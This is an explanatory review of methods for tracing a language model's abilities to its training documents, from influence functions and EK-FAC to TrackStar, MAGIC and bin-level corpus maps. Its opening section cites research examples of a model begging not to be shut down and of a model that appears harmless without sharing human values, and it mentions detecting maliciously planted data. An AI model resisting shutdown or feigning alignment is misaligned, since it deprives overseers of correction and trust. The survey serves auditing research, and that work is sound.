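# Tracing a language model's abilities to its training data

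## What it means to trace an ability to training documents

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), starts the field's history with linear regression, where statisticians wanted to find the one outlying data point that had distorted the fitted line. Researchers have since applied the idea to large language models. The behaviour they trace may be a single output, such as the answer to one question, or an ability, meaning something the model can do across many inputs, such as two-step arithmetic.

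People who build and audit these models want such tracing because they cannot tell from an output alone how the model produced it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the University of Toronto and the AI developer Anthropic, gives the examples of a model that correctly solves a maths problem and a model that begs the user not to shut it down. Either model might be stitching together passages from its training data or making new combinations of what it has stored. Grosse and colleagues expected the difference to matter for forecasts of AI progress and for methods of aligning AI systems with human preferences. They also described an extreme case, in which a model gives the replies its users associate with a harmless assistant but does not share human values. They thought this was very unlikely in the models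 of 2023 but hard to rule out.

Identifying the training documents behind a reply would help to separate these explanations. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a plain-language summary of the same work, explains that if a model splices passages together, the documents that most influence a reply should express nearly the same thoughts as the reply. If they share only a theme with it, the model has probably acquired a more general concept. Developers also have practical reasons to trace outputs, such as choosing better training data for a task or finding mislabelled and maliciously planted examples.

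### How documents change a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). During training, a program runs documents through the model and computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each next token. To get the loss on a document, the program takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token that came next, and adds these up. A token given a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. The log-probability of a text is the negative of its loss, so the loss falls exactly when the log-probability rises.

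The program then computes each document's gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would make that document's text more probable. It combines the gradients of a batch of documents, moves the parameters a small step in the combined direction, and goes on to the next batch. Each step changes many parameters slightly, and later steps change them again. The finished model contains no record of what each document contributed, so researchers tracing an ability have to infer it.

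Training also comes in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, uses general text such as web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning covers the later, smaller stages that shape behaviour, for instance by training on sample replies or rewarding correct answers. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 family of models. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Ai2 pretrained the smaller Olmo 3 model on 5.93 trillion tokens, used another 150 billion in an intermediate stage, and reported 45 billion for fine-tuning the whole family. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for less than one per cent of the text, but an ability could still come from it. The 2023 Anthropic study would have missed such a source because it computed influence only for pretrained models.

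### The counterfactual question

Behind attribution stands a counterfactual: how would the model behave had this document been absent from its training data? The exact answer is the leave-one-out effect. It is defined for a document and a query, the query being the output whose sources one is looking for, usually a prompt with its completion. One trains a model on everything, trains a second model on everything except the document, and subtracts:

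leave-one-out effect = log-probability of the completion under the full model − log-probability of the completion under the model trained without the document

If the full model gives the completion a probability of 0.20 and the model trained without the document gives it 0.19, the document's effect is log 0.20 − log 0.19, or about 0.05. The document made the completion more likely if this value is positive and less likely if it is negative. Grosse and colleagues instead consider the effect of adding a copy of a document. For very small changes in a document's weight, increasing and decreasing the weight have nearly equal and opposite effects.

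Nobody can run this experiment across the whole corpus of a modern model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining its larger model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,263,587,168 distinct documents in the pretraining corpus. Retraining once per document, one run after another on that cluster, would take roughly 160 million years. Using more clusters would shorten the time but not reduce the cost, which would be about 3.5 quadrillion dollars at the $2.75 million that *Olmo 3* gives for the whole 56-day run, including fine-tuning.

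Even that would give only a noisy answer. Training is partly random because the starting parameters and the order of the documents vary from run to run. Two models trained on identical data can therefore differ in their predictions by more than the effect of a single document, so the experimenter has to repeat each comparison and average the results. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the precision wanted, so measuring an effect ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many models.

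Retraining a model to measure the effect of removing documents takes a lot of compute, even when the model is small. *LoRIF* (2026) tested the removal of 50 individual training examples from GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, all with the same starting point and document order. That made 2,550 training runs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) removed groups of sentences instead, and trained 270 versions of a model with 67 million parameters to check its attribution scores. The paper describes the same check as infeasible at larger scale on the project's budget, and cautions that passing it does not show that a score predicts the size of an effect.

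Even with unlimited compute, leave-one-out can miss the documents that produce an ability. If a thousand documents teach the same thing, removing any one of them may have no measurable effect, though removing all of them would destroy the ability. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the combined effect of related training examples is generally larger than the sum of their separate effects.

### Stating, resembling and causing

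A training document can state the answer, resemble the output, or have caused the output. Documents have one of these properties without the others more often than one would expect, so searching the training data for the same words or the same fact may not find the source of an output.

A model might complete the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with "USA". An encyclopedia entry on the college states the answer. A page that lists other universities, each "located in the following country", closely resembles the text but doesn't mention Carleton. The documents that caused the completion are the ones whose absence from the training data would have made it less probable, and they might include neither of these. The model may instead have learned from thousands of unrelated pages that institutions with "College" in their names tend to be American.

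Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found this split when they traced facts of this type in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They counted a passage as stating a fact if the fact followed from it. To estimate a passage's causal effect, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. BM25, a standard keyword search formula that uses no information about the model, was better at finding passages that state the fact. Their own gradient-based method, TrackStar, was better at finding passages that raised that probability. Many of those passages did state the fact, but others only reinforced an expectation about common names or about the kind of relation in question. Training a finished model on a passage for one extra step differs from never having trained on it, so this measurement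 is also a stand-in for the counterfactual.

Which methods look good depends on how they are scored. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) proposed the task of "fact tracing", which is finding the documents that taught a model a fact, and reported that keyword search beat the attribution methods of the time. But its benchmark scored methods on whether they retrieved passages containing the fact. A poor score is evidence that a method is bad at finding such passages, but whether it is also evidence that the method is bad at identifying causes depends on how often those passages are the ones that taught the model the fact.

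A word-for-word match between a model's output and a training document does not prove that the document caused the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights the stretches of a model's reply that occur verbatim in its training data. In one example, a model solves a combinatorics competition problem, and the line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 appears verbatim in the fine-tuning data. The model may have learned the calculation there, but it could have written the same line after learning the formula from other documents, because any correct working of that step looks much the same. Liu and colleagues caution that the retrieved documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output.

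A cleaner separation is possible when the experimenter invents the facts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on made-up functions, each of which always returns one fixed value. The model could have learned those values only from the documents that describe them. Yu and colleagues then added an equal number of distractors, documents that copy the format of the test question but concern an irrelevant function. A distractor looks more like the query than any true source does, and it contains none of the answer. (It might still make the model more fluent at that format of question, which would be a causal contribution of another sort. The experiment settles where the answer came from, which is narrower than everything that made the output likely.)

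A document also doesn't have to look relevant to matter. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data to test whether highly scored examples affect the output. On average they did, but they did not always contain the grammatical phenomenon or factual knowledge being tested. A reader who finds an odd document among the top-scoring ones therefore cannot tell by eye whether it is an error of the method or a real, unexpected source.

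### From one output to an ability

Everything so far concerns a single query. To ask which documents caused an ability such as "social reasoning", researchers must first decide which questions test it. Matlin and colleagues used SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, and compared it with a set of science reasoning questions and two sets of knowledge questions. For each document in their sample, they averaged its influence scores across all the questions in a set. An influence score estimates how a query's log-probability would change if the document had slightly more weight in training. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the combined effect on several test cases joint influence, and note that for most methods it is the sum of the separate scores.

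A document's average effect over a set of questions doesn't show how that effect is spread among them. For example, with 100 questions, one document might raise the log-probability of a single answer by 1 and leave the other 99 unchanged, while another raises the log-probability of every answer by 0.01. Both have an average effect of 0.01, but the second looks like a source of the ability, while the first looks like a source of one answer, perhaps because it contains that answer.

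The questions also have features unrelated to the ability, such as their format. Chang and colleagues found that, even after the usual corrections, the passages ranked highest for their factual prompts were often ones that merely mimicked the task's template, so they adjusted the method to give less weight to whatever the prompts had in common. Matlin and colleagues scored the questions that the model got right separately from those it got wrong, since documents that push it towards wrong answers are sources of its errors.

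One could try to avoid choosing queries. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores a training example by how far its gradient step moves the parameters towards their final values. Part of the motive is that a model partway through training may have acquired some of what a task needs and still fail the task, which makes scores based on performance hard to compare between stages. The paper's scores show which data shaped the model but not which ability the data shaped.

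### The families of method

Exact leave-one-out takes too much compute, so every practical method replaces it with something that takes less. Some methods retrain on subsets of the data. One of these, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call downsampling, trains a number of models, each on a random portion of the data, and compares the average loss on the query between models trained with a given document and models trained without it. Each run provides evidence about every document, so downsampling needs far fewer runs than leave-one-out, but still too many for large language models, which take a lot of compute to pretrain even once.

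Text search needs no retraining and no access to the model. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. OLMoTrace finds exact matches in 4.6 trillion tokens within about 4.5 seconds. These tools are fast enough for everyday use, but they only identify documents that state a fact or resemble the query. Concluding that those documents caused the model's ability requires a further assumption.

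Gradient-based methods compare the gradients of a training document and a query, using the finished model or copies saved during training. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on the document should also have made the query's completion more probable. Influence functions, the best-known of these methods, add a correction for the curvature of the loss. Matlin and colleagues describe even these scores as associational, meaning that a high score suggests a document matters but doesn't prove it. They then used unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the effect of chosen data, to test whether the ability got worse.

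Every family of methods requires the training documents, which most leading developers keep private. Much of the independent work therefore uses Olmo, as Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) explains in the case of Matlin's group. Scoring the documents also takes a lot of compute. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing a gradient for every sequence in a pretraining corpus requires as much computation as pretraining did, and that a naive implementation would have to repeat it for each new query.

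## How influence is estimated in a model with billions of parameters

An influence function estimates how a model would change if a document were removed from its training data, without retraining the model. It uses calculus to find how fast the trained parameters would change if the document's weight in training changed very slightly, then extrapolates from that rate. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s to measure how much one observation affects an estimate, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced it to machine learning in 2017.

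### Deriving the formula

Let θ stand for all the model's parameters, written as one long list of numbers, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on a document z. Training on N documents looks for the θ with the lowest average loss, J(θ). Call that value θ*. Now give one document z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters shift, and they become a function of ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

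At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the list of derivatives, one for each parameter. ∇L points towards higher loss, so the document's gradient, the push that makes its text more probable, is −∇L.

This equation holds for every small ε, so one can differentiate both sides with respect to ε. The first term becomes H × dθ*/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The second becomes ∇L(z, θ*) plus a term multiplied by ε, which vanishes at ε = 0. That leaves H × dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore

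dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters. A gradient of a given size from one document moves them much less in directions where the loss curves steeply than in directions where it is nearly flat.

To get from the parameters to a query, let f(θ) be the log-probability of the query's completion. By the chain rule,

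influence score = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

where the raised T means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Adding a second copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N and removing it to ε = −1/N, so the score divided by N estimates the leave-one-out effect.

### A worked example

Take a model with a single parameter θ, its guess at a typical value for the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The loss on a number x is half the squared error, ½(θ − x)². The θ with the lowest average loss is the mean, 3. The slope of the loss on x is θ − x, so at θ = 3 the number 6 has a slope of −3, and the curvature is 1 everywhere. The formula gives

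dθ*/dε = −(1)⁻¹ × (−3) = 3

Removing the 6 means setting ε = −1/3. The predicted change is 3 × (−1/3) = −1, which takes the estimate from 3 to 2. The true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the formula gets the direction right but predicts only two thirds of the actual change.

The error arises because the formula uses the curvature (the Hessian) of the full data, but removing the 6 lowers the curvature from 1 to 2/3. The estimate therefore moves one and a half times as far as the formula predicts. For a number at distance d from the mean of N numbers, the formula predicts a shift of d/N, but the true shift is d/(N − 1). With d = 3 and N = 3, these are 1 and 1.5. With N = 1,000, they are 0.003 and 0.003003. In a corpus of a billion documents, this error is negligible when a single document is removed, but not when a large group is removed together.

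Estimating the effect on a query adds a second approximation, which treats the query's log-probability as changing at a constant rate as θ moves. Suppose the query is the number 4, with a log-probability of −½(θ − 4)² plus a constant. At θ = 3 this rises with a slope of 1, so the score of the 6 is 1 × 3 = 3. The scores of the 2 and the 1 are −1 and −2. The estimated drop in log-probability from removing the 6 is therefore 3 × 1/3 = 1, but the actual drop is 2.625. Part of the difference comes from the error above. The rest arises because the log-probability falls faster and faster as θ moves away from 4. All three scores still have the right sign and are in the right order, which may be enough for someone searching for sources.

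### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumed that there is one best θ* and that training reached it. Neither is true of a language model.

The best parameter values may not be unique. Suppose the guess in the example were the sum of two parameters, a and b. Then a = 1 and b = 2 would do as well as a = 0 and b = 3, or any other pair that sums to 3. The loss is flat along the line of such pairs, so the curvature in that direction is zero, and H has no inverse because inverting it would require dividing by zero. A network with more parameters than its data can determine has many such flat directions, and which of the equally good solutions it reaches depends on where training started.

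Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, because further training costs money and can make the model worse on new text. The slope of the loss is then not zero, although the derivation assumes it is. The loss may also curve downwards in some directions, and along those the formula would predict parameter changes with the wrong sign.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists. With λ = 0.1, the influence of the 6 in the two-parameter example is 2.86 instead of 3.

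Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured how much this matters. They used small networks trained on the Iris data, a collection of flower measurements, so that they could compute the exact Hessian. They compared the estimates with actual retraining by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For a tiny network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature in the flat directions, the correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay it was 0.508. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. On ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, even the retraining gave noisy results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still reports that the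 original formula performs poorly in practice.

### What the estimate measures instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the source of the mismatch and split it into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula describes a small movement away from the trained ones.
- Damping holds the parameters close to where they were.
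- If the model had not finished training, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The formula extrapolates along a straight line.
- The software solves the matrix equation only approximately.

The difference in starting point, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the mismatch on tasks from image classification to language modelling. In most networks, the errors from extrapolation and the matrix solver were at least ten times smaller.

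Unfinished training shows why Bae and colleagues did not regard all of this as error. Suppose training on 1, 2 and 6 stopped early, with the estimate at 2.5. Continuing without the 6 would lower the estimate to 1.5, a change of −1. But continuing with the 6 would have raised it to 3, so the change of −1 combines the effect of removing the 6 (−1.5) with the effect of extra training (+0.5). Someone who asks about the 6 wants only the effect of removing it.

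They therefore proposed that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question, and they defined the quantity in question as the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Call the parameters at which training stopped θˢ. The PBRF tracks how the θ that minimises the following sum changes with ε:

average of D(outputs at θ, outputs at θˢ) over the training data + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

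D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from their old values. When the loss is half the squared error, D is half the squared distance between the old and new outputs. For a language model, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The last term penalises changes to the parameters. The PBRF therefore describes how the trained model would change if one adjusted the weight on document z's loss while keeping the model's other predictions and its parameters near their present values.

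At ε = 0 the minimum is θˢ by construction, whether or not training had finished. Differentiating as before gives −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ). Here I is the identity matrix, so λI adds λ to the curvature in every direction. G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as changing in proportion to changes in its parameters. G has no negative curvature, so the inverse exists for any positive λ. Researchers had adopted this damped formula as a makeshift, but according to *Steering by Influence* (2026) it is exact for the PBRF. The PBRF has caught on as a standard of comparison. For example, *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges its estimates for whole groups of documents against the PBRF rather than against retraining on the original objective.

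The PBRF only indirectly shows what the model would have been like without the documents, which is what anyone tracing an ability wants to know. A document might have mattered early in training by helping to form a mechanism that later documents built on, and slightly adjusting the finished model may not reveal this. Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits and large-scale reorganisations of what a network has learned, and they did not test how well the PBRF captures the training events they cared about. New abilities may well come from such events, so this is a serious limitation for tracing abilities.

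### Inverting the curvature

G has one row and one column for every parameter. For the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, with 52 billion parameters, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Earlier work avoided writing the matrix down. An algorithm called LiSSA, for instance, starts from one query's gradient and repeatedly corrects an estimate of the product of that gradient and the inverse. It often needs thousands of corrections, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and the whole process must be repeated for each query.

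Grosse and colleagues used a method, based on K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), that approximates the matrix itself in a form that is easy to invert. For example, a layer that turns 4,000 input values into 16,000 output values has 64 million weights. For a single token, the derivative of the loss with respect to any weight is the input value that the weight multiplies times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output that the weight feeds. The whole gradient for the layer is thus a multiplication table made from a list of 4,000 numbers and a list of 16,000.

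K-FAC makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the layers are independent, which leaves a separate block of the matrix for each layer. The second is that the inputs and output derivatives within a layer vary independently. The block then factors into a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix for the inputs and a 16,000 × 16,000 matrix for the outputs, which can be inverted separately. Together they have 272 million entries, compared with 4.1 quadrillion in the full block.

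K-FAC's assumption about inputs and outputs is crude. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions (the principal axes of the two small matrices) but measures the curvature along each one from sampled gradients. This adds one number per weight, and damping adds λ to each of these numbers. The method needs a lot of memory. For the layer above, the stored matrices take up a little over five times as much space as the weights, and for the largest models Grosse and colleagues had to break the matrices into smaller blocks. They also applied the method only to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, as fixed.

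On a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both agreed with it better than a comparison of raw gradients with no curvature correction. This agreement shows that the approximation is sound, but not that the PBRF is the right target.

### The cost of the training gradients

Once the curvature has been estimated, one multiplies the inverse matrix by the query's gradient and stores the result. Doing this first avoids repeating the matrix multiplication for every training document. Each document then requires only its own gradient and one dot product with the stored vector.

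Computing those gradients is now the main expense, since covering a whole corpus for one query takes about as much work as pretraining did.

Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the computation needed to search the training data. In one, they used keyword search to pick the 10,000 sequences that best matched each query, and computed gradients only for those. This takes little compute, but it misses the most interesting cases, in which a document influences the output without sharing its words.

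Their other solution was to handle many queries in one pass. A training document's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so they could compute it once, compare it with every stored query and discard it. But each stored query takes up as much memory as the layers it covers. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed each layer's share into a low-rank approximation, a product of two thin matrices with rank 32. For the layer above, this replaces 64 million numbers with 640,000, and the scores hardly changed. Hundreds of queries then fit in memory together.

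Even so, they did not search the whole corpus. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each, after estimating that about 5 million would usually yield as many highly influential sequences as the keyword filter did. The sequences at the top of their lists are the most influential in a sample, and the rest of the corpus probably contains more influential ones.

### How TrackStar compresses gradients

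Batching fails when someone thinks of a new question the following week, because the training gradients are gone. Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar so that they could compute each training document's gradient once, shrink it, and keep it for all later queries. The same steps turn both the training document and the query into a short list of numbers:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every parameter except those that represent individual tokens.
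2. Divide each entry by its typical size. The optimiser, the program that updates the parameters, already tracks this during training. Without the division, a few parameters with habitually large gradients would dominate every comparison.
3. Shrink the list to 65,536 numbers by random projection, in which each new number is a randomly weighted sum of the old ones. Comparisons between the shortened lists come out close to comparisons between the originals.
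4. Correct for curvature with a matrix estimated from the shortened gradients themselves.
5. Scale the result to length 1.

The score is the product of the two finished lists, which makes it a cosine similarity between −1 and 1.

In step 4, Chang and colleagues blended a matrix estimated from pretraining documents with one estimated from the test questions, giving the second 90 or 99 per cent of the weight. This discounts documents that merely imitate the format of the question, and they tuned the blend to suppress about 1,000 of the 65,536 gradient components. Step 5 keeps documents with unusually large gradients from appearing near the top for every query. It also means that a TrackStar score no longer estimates a change in log-probability, so the score can be used to rank documents for a query but not to tell how much the top one matters.

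They applied this to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 160 billion tokens of its pretraining text, which came to 365 million documents. At four bytes per number, the compressed gradients would fill about 96 terabytes, which is large but feasible. Uncompressed gradients would take more than 100,000 times as much space.

### Following the training run

The methods so far use only the finished model, while *unrolling* follows the steps of training. If the step size is η, one training step on document z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ). The next step then starts from a slightly different place, where the slope is slightly different, and this multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηH. In the example of the three numbers, with η = ½ and a curvature of 1, every later step halves the remaining displacement. Unrolling multiplies these factors along the run to find how much of each displacement remains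 at the end of training.

If the 6 gets a little extra weight at every step of a very long run, what remains of the pushes adds up to 3 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 3, which matches the influence function's estimate. The inverse Hessian gives the value of this sum when the curvature stays constant and training never ends. Unrolling assumes neither condition, and it can give the same document different scores at the start and end of training.

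MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published in 2025, does this calculation exactly by working backwards through every update. That requires the model's state at each step, which is far too much to store for a long run, so the program saves some states and recomputes the rest. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to balance storage against recomputation. In the original scheme, storage grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, but computation grows somewhat faster than the number of steps. In their own scheme, computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, and storage grows with its square root.

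SOURCE gives up some accuracy to reduce computation. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and each document's gradient as constant within a segment, so it needs only a handful of saved copies of the model. On a small fine-tuned model, Quirke and colleagues found that MAGIC's estimates matched the results of retraining far better than SOURCE's did, and that SOURCE's matched them better than those of EK-FAC or TrackStar.

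Both methods need copies of the model from partway through training. For models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers released only the final parameters, outsiders can unroll their own fine-tuning runs but not the pretraining. The largest case that Quirke and colleagues report is such a fine-tuning run, of a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and left the original ones frozen. Attribution of this kind would not find the source of an ability that came from pretraining.

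### Avoiding the Hessian

Several groups have tried to do without the inverse Hessian. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single trained model with a probability distribution over nearby parameter settings, in which settings with lower loss are more probable. By a standard result in statistics, a document's influence then equals minus the covariance between its loss and the query's log-probability. A document therefore gets a high score if the settings that give it a lower loss also tend to make the query more probable.

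One can check this on the three numbers. Weighting each θ by the exponential of minus the total loss gives a bell curve centred on 3 with a variance of 1/3. The covariance between θ and the loss on 6 is −1, so a second copy of the 6 should raise the estimate by 1, as the influence function predicts. Unlike the influence function, the covariance exists even where the Hessian has no inverse. But estimating it requires sampling many parameter settings, and every sample means running all the documents through the model again. Kreer and colleagues give about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens as the present limits, and they say it is still an open question how to choose the method's settings.

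*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence without computing gradients with respect to the model's own parameters. The method resembles pooled blood testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples and works out who is infected from the pattern of positive pools. It assigns each training document at random to several of up to 1,000 overlapping subsets. For each subset, it fits a "steering operator", a small adjustment to the frozen model's internal activations (the values the model computes as it processes text). The operator improves the model's performance on that subset while changing its other predictions as little as possible. Given a query, the method applies each operator in turn, records how the loss changes, and finds the document scores that best explain these changes while leaving most scores at zero.

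The largest run took only 9.9 hours on one processor. The method needs few measurements because Dagli and colleagues assume that only a few documents matter for each query. If about 50 of 11.4 million training examples are influential, theory suggests that about 600 measurements can be enough, up to a constant factor. But Grosse and colleagues found that the top one per cent of sequences accounted for only 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. If an ability draws on one per cent of the 11.4 million examples, or 114,000 documents, 1,000 measurements can't recover their separate scores.

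Dagli and colleagues present the method as grounded in the effects of retraining on subsets, but they fit the operators without any retrained models. They use retraining only to test the scores. On pretraining data, the scores' average correlation with the retraining results was below 0.2, though this was still the best of the methods they compared.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, estimate a document's effect on an output by measuring the output's effect on the document. They train one copy of the model towards the output and another away from it, for ten steps each, and then compute the loss on every training document under both copies. They count the documents whose loss differs most as the sources. One reason to expect this to work is that the Hessian in the influence formula is symmetric,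 so the effect of a document on a query equals the effect of the query on the document. The method relies on a broader version of this idea, the "mirrored influence hypothesis", which is an assumption once the changes are no longer tiny.

Computing a loss takes less work than computing a gradient and needs no gradient storage, but each new query requires two passes over the whole corpus. The method also ranks documents by the absolute size of the difference in loss, so a document that made the output less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

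### Building the answer into the model

Developers who control training can also record where the data came from as the model learns. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five fine-tuning datasets its own tag. They trained 8-billion-parameter models to add the right tag after a reply whenever a special debug marker preceded the prompt, and to reply normally otherwise. On held-out questions from the five datasets, the models produced the right tag about 96 per cent of the time.

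A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters, trained to sort text by dataset, did slightly better, at about 98 per cent. It had no access to the larger model's parameters, so a method can score highly on this test just by recognising which dataset a question resembles. Mo and colleagues report that their models kept most of their accuracy when the answer was a single letter, while the accuracy of the outside methods fell sharply. That suggests the tags depend on more than the style of the reply, but it isn't evidence that the tagged dataset caused the reply. The tags also can't trace an ability that arose in pretraining, or from several datasets together in a way that nobody labelled.

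### Tools and the scale they reach

Bergson, a software library that Quirke and colleagues released, includes TrackStar, EK-FAC, SOURCE and MAGIC. It also handles behaviours, such as flattery, that have no single correct completion to use as a query. The user generates many replies to a prompt, has another model score how strongly each shows the behaviour, and weights the replies' gradients by those scores to produce the query gradient.

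Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) focus on speed in *dattri-LLM*. Their library often keeps a gradient as the two lists of numbers that K-FAC uses, and compares two documents through those lists without multiplying them out. For the layer of 64 million weights, this saves memory for any text shorter than 3,200 tokens. Because the amount of arithmetic depends on the text's length and the layer's shape, the library estimates it for both methods and uses the one that needs less. On average, it ran 3.2 times as fast as the fastest rival library.

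The table gives the largest scale that each approach has reached in the work described above.

| Method | Largest model (parameters) | Training text scored |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC with batched queries | 52 billion | at least 5 billion tokens |
| TrackStar | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens |
| MAGIC, in Bergson | 7 billion, adapters only | 130 million tokens |
| Bayesian influence functions | about 3 billion | 50 million tokens |
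| STRIDE | 1.38 billion (32 billion for illustrative examples) | 18.2 billion tokens |
| Bidirectional optimisation | GPT-2-style small model | 230 million tokens |
| EK-FAC, in dattri-LLM | 110 billion | 262,144 tokens, in a speed test |

The last row shows why model size alone is a poor guide to the scale of an attribution run. Liu, Zhou and colleagues showed that curvature-corrected attribution for a 110-billion-parameter model fits on four processors, but each run scored only 512 sequences. TrackStar covered its model's whole pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens, but that corpus is less than 3 per cent of the size of the one Ai2 used to pretrain the smaller Olmo 3 model.

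## Which regions of a corpus support an ability

Attribution scores for individual documents are noisy, so a document can easily rank near the top of a list without being a real source of the ability. One response is to average the scores within groups of documents, such as personal blogs about health. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this for a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining corpus has more than a billion documents. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* is the conference version of their study, which looked at social reasoning.

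### What averaging gains and loses

Suppose documents of one kind have a true score of 0.05, and each estimate is typically off by 1. A single estimate then carries almost no information. If the errors are independent, the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of documents. For 10,000 documents it is about 0.01, which is small enough to clearly distinguish the true score from zero.

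Averaging cancels out only the errors that differ from document to document. If a method overrates every page of questions and answers because such pages look like a test, averaging its scores for 10,000 of them gives a precise estimate that is still too high.

Averaging also hides differences within a group. An average of 0.05 could come from 10,000 documents that each help a little, or from 50 that help a lot. Someone chose the categories, and an ability might depend on a kind of text that doesn't match any of them, such as accounts of people admitting mistakes, which could be spread thinly over dozens of groups. Averaging also ignores the extra effect that related documents tend to have together.

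Still, the individual documents can be very hard to interpret. Matlin and colleagues ran a further set of tests on social and moral judgement and looked for documents that scored highly on several of them. The document that scored highly on the most tests, six in all, was a tutorial that their classifier had labelled as adult content.

### Building the map

The model was the smaller Olmo 3. Its pretraining corpus has about 3.87 billion entries, but many are repeats, because Ai2 included higher-quality documents more than once. Removing the repeats left 1.26 billion documents. A classifier then gave documents one of 24 topics, such as Literature or Transportation, and one of 24 formats, such as News Article or FAQ. Each of the 576 combinations of topic and format is a bin.

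The bins cover 1.10 billion documents from web crawls and PDFs. The corpus also includes educational code, maths pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia, but these appear to lie outside the grid, so the map may miss some of the text that matters most for science questions.

Matlin and colleagues sampled 10,000 documents from each bin, or every document in bins that had fewer, for a total of 5.68 million documents and about 10.5 billion tokens. A proportional sample would have contained very few documents from the small bins, since the largest bin has over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest.

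The map samples the same number of documents from each bin, whatever the bin's size. Academic writing about science and technology accounts for 44 million documents and 14 per cent of the classified tokens, while the bin for Literature and Customer Support has about 34,000 documents and a share of the tokens that rounds to zero. Each supplies 10,000 documents to the sample. The map can therefore show that a typical document in a region helps, but a small region of very helpful documents may have contributed little to the finished model.

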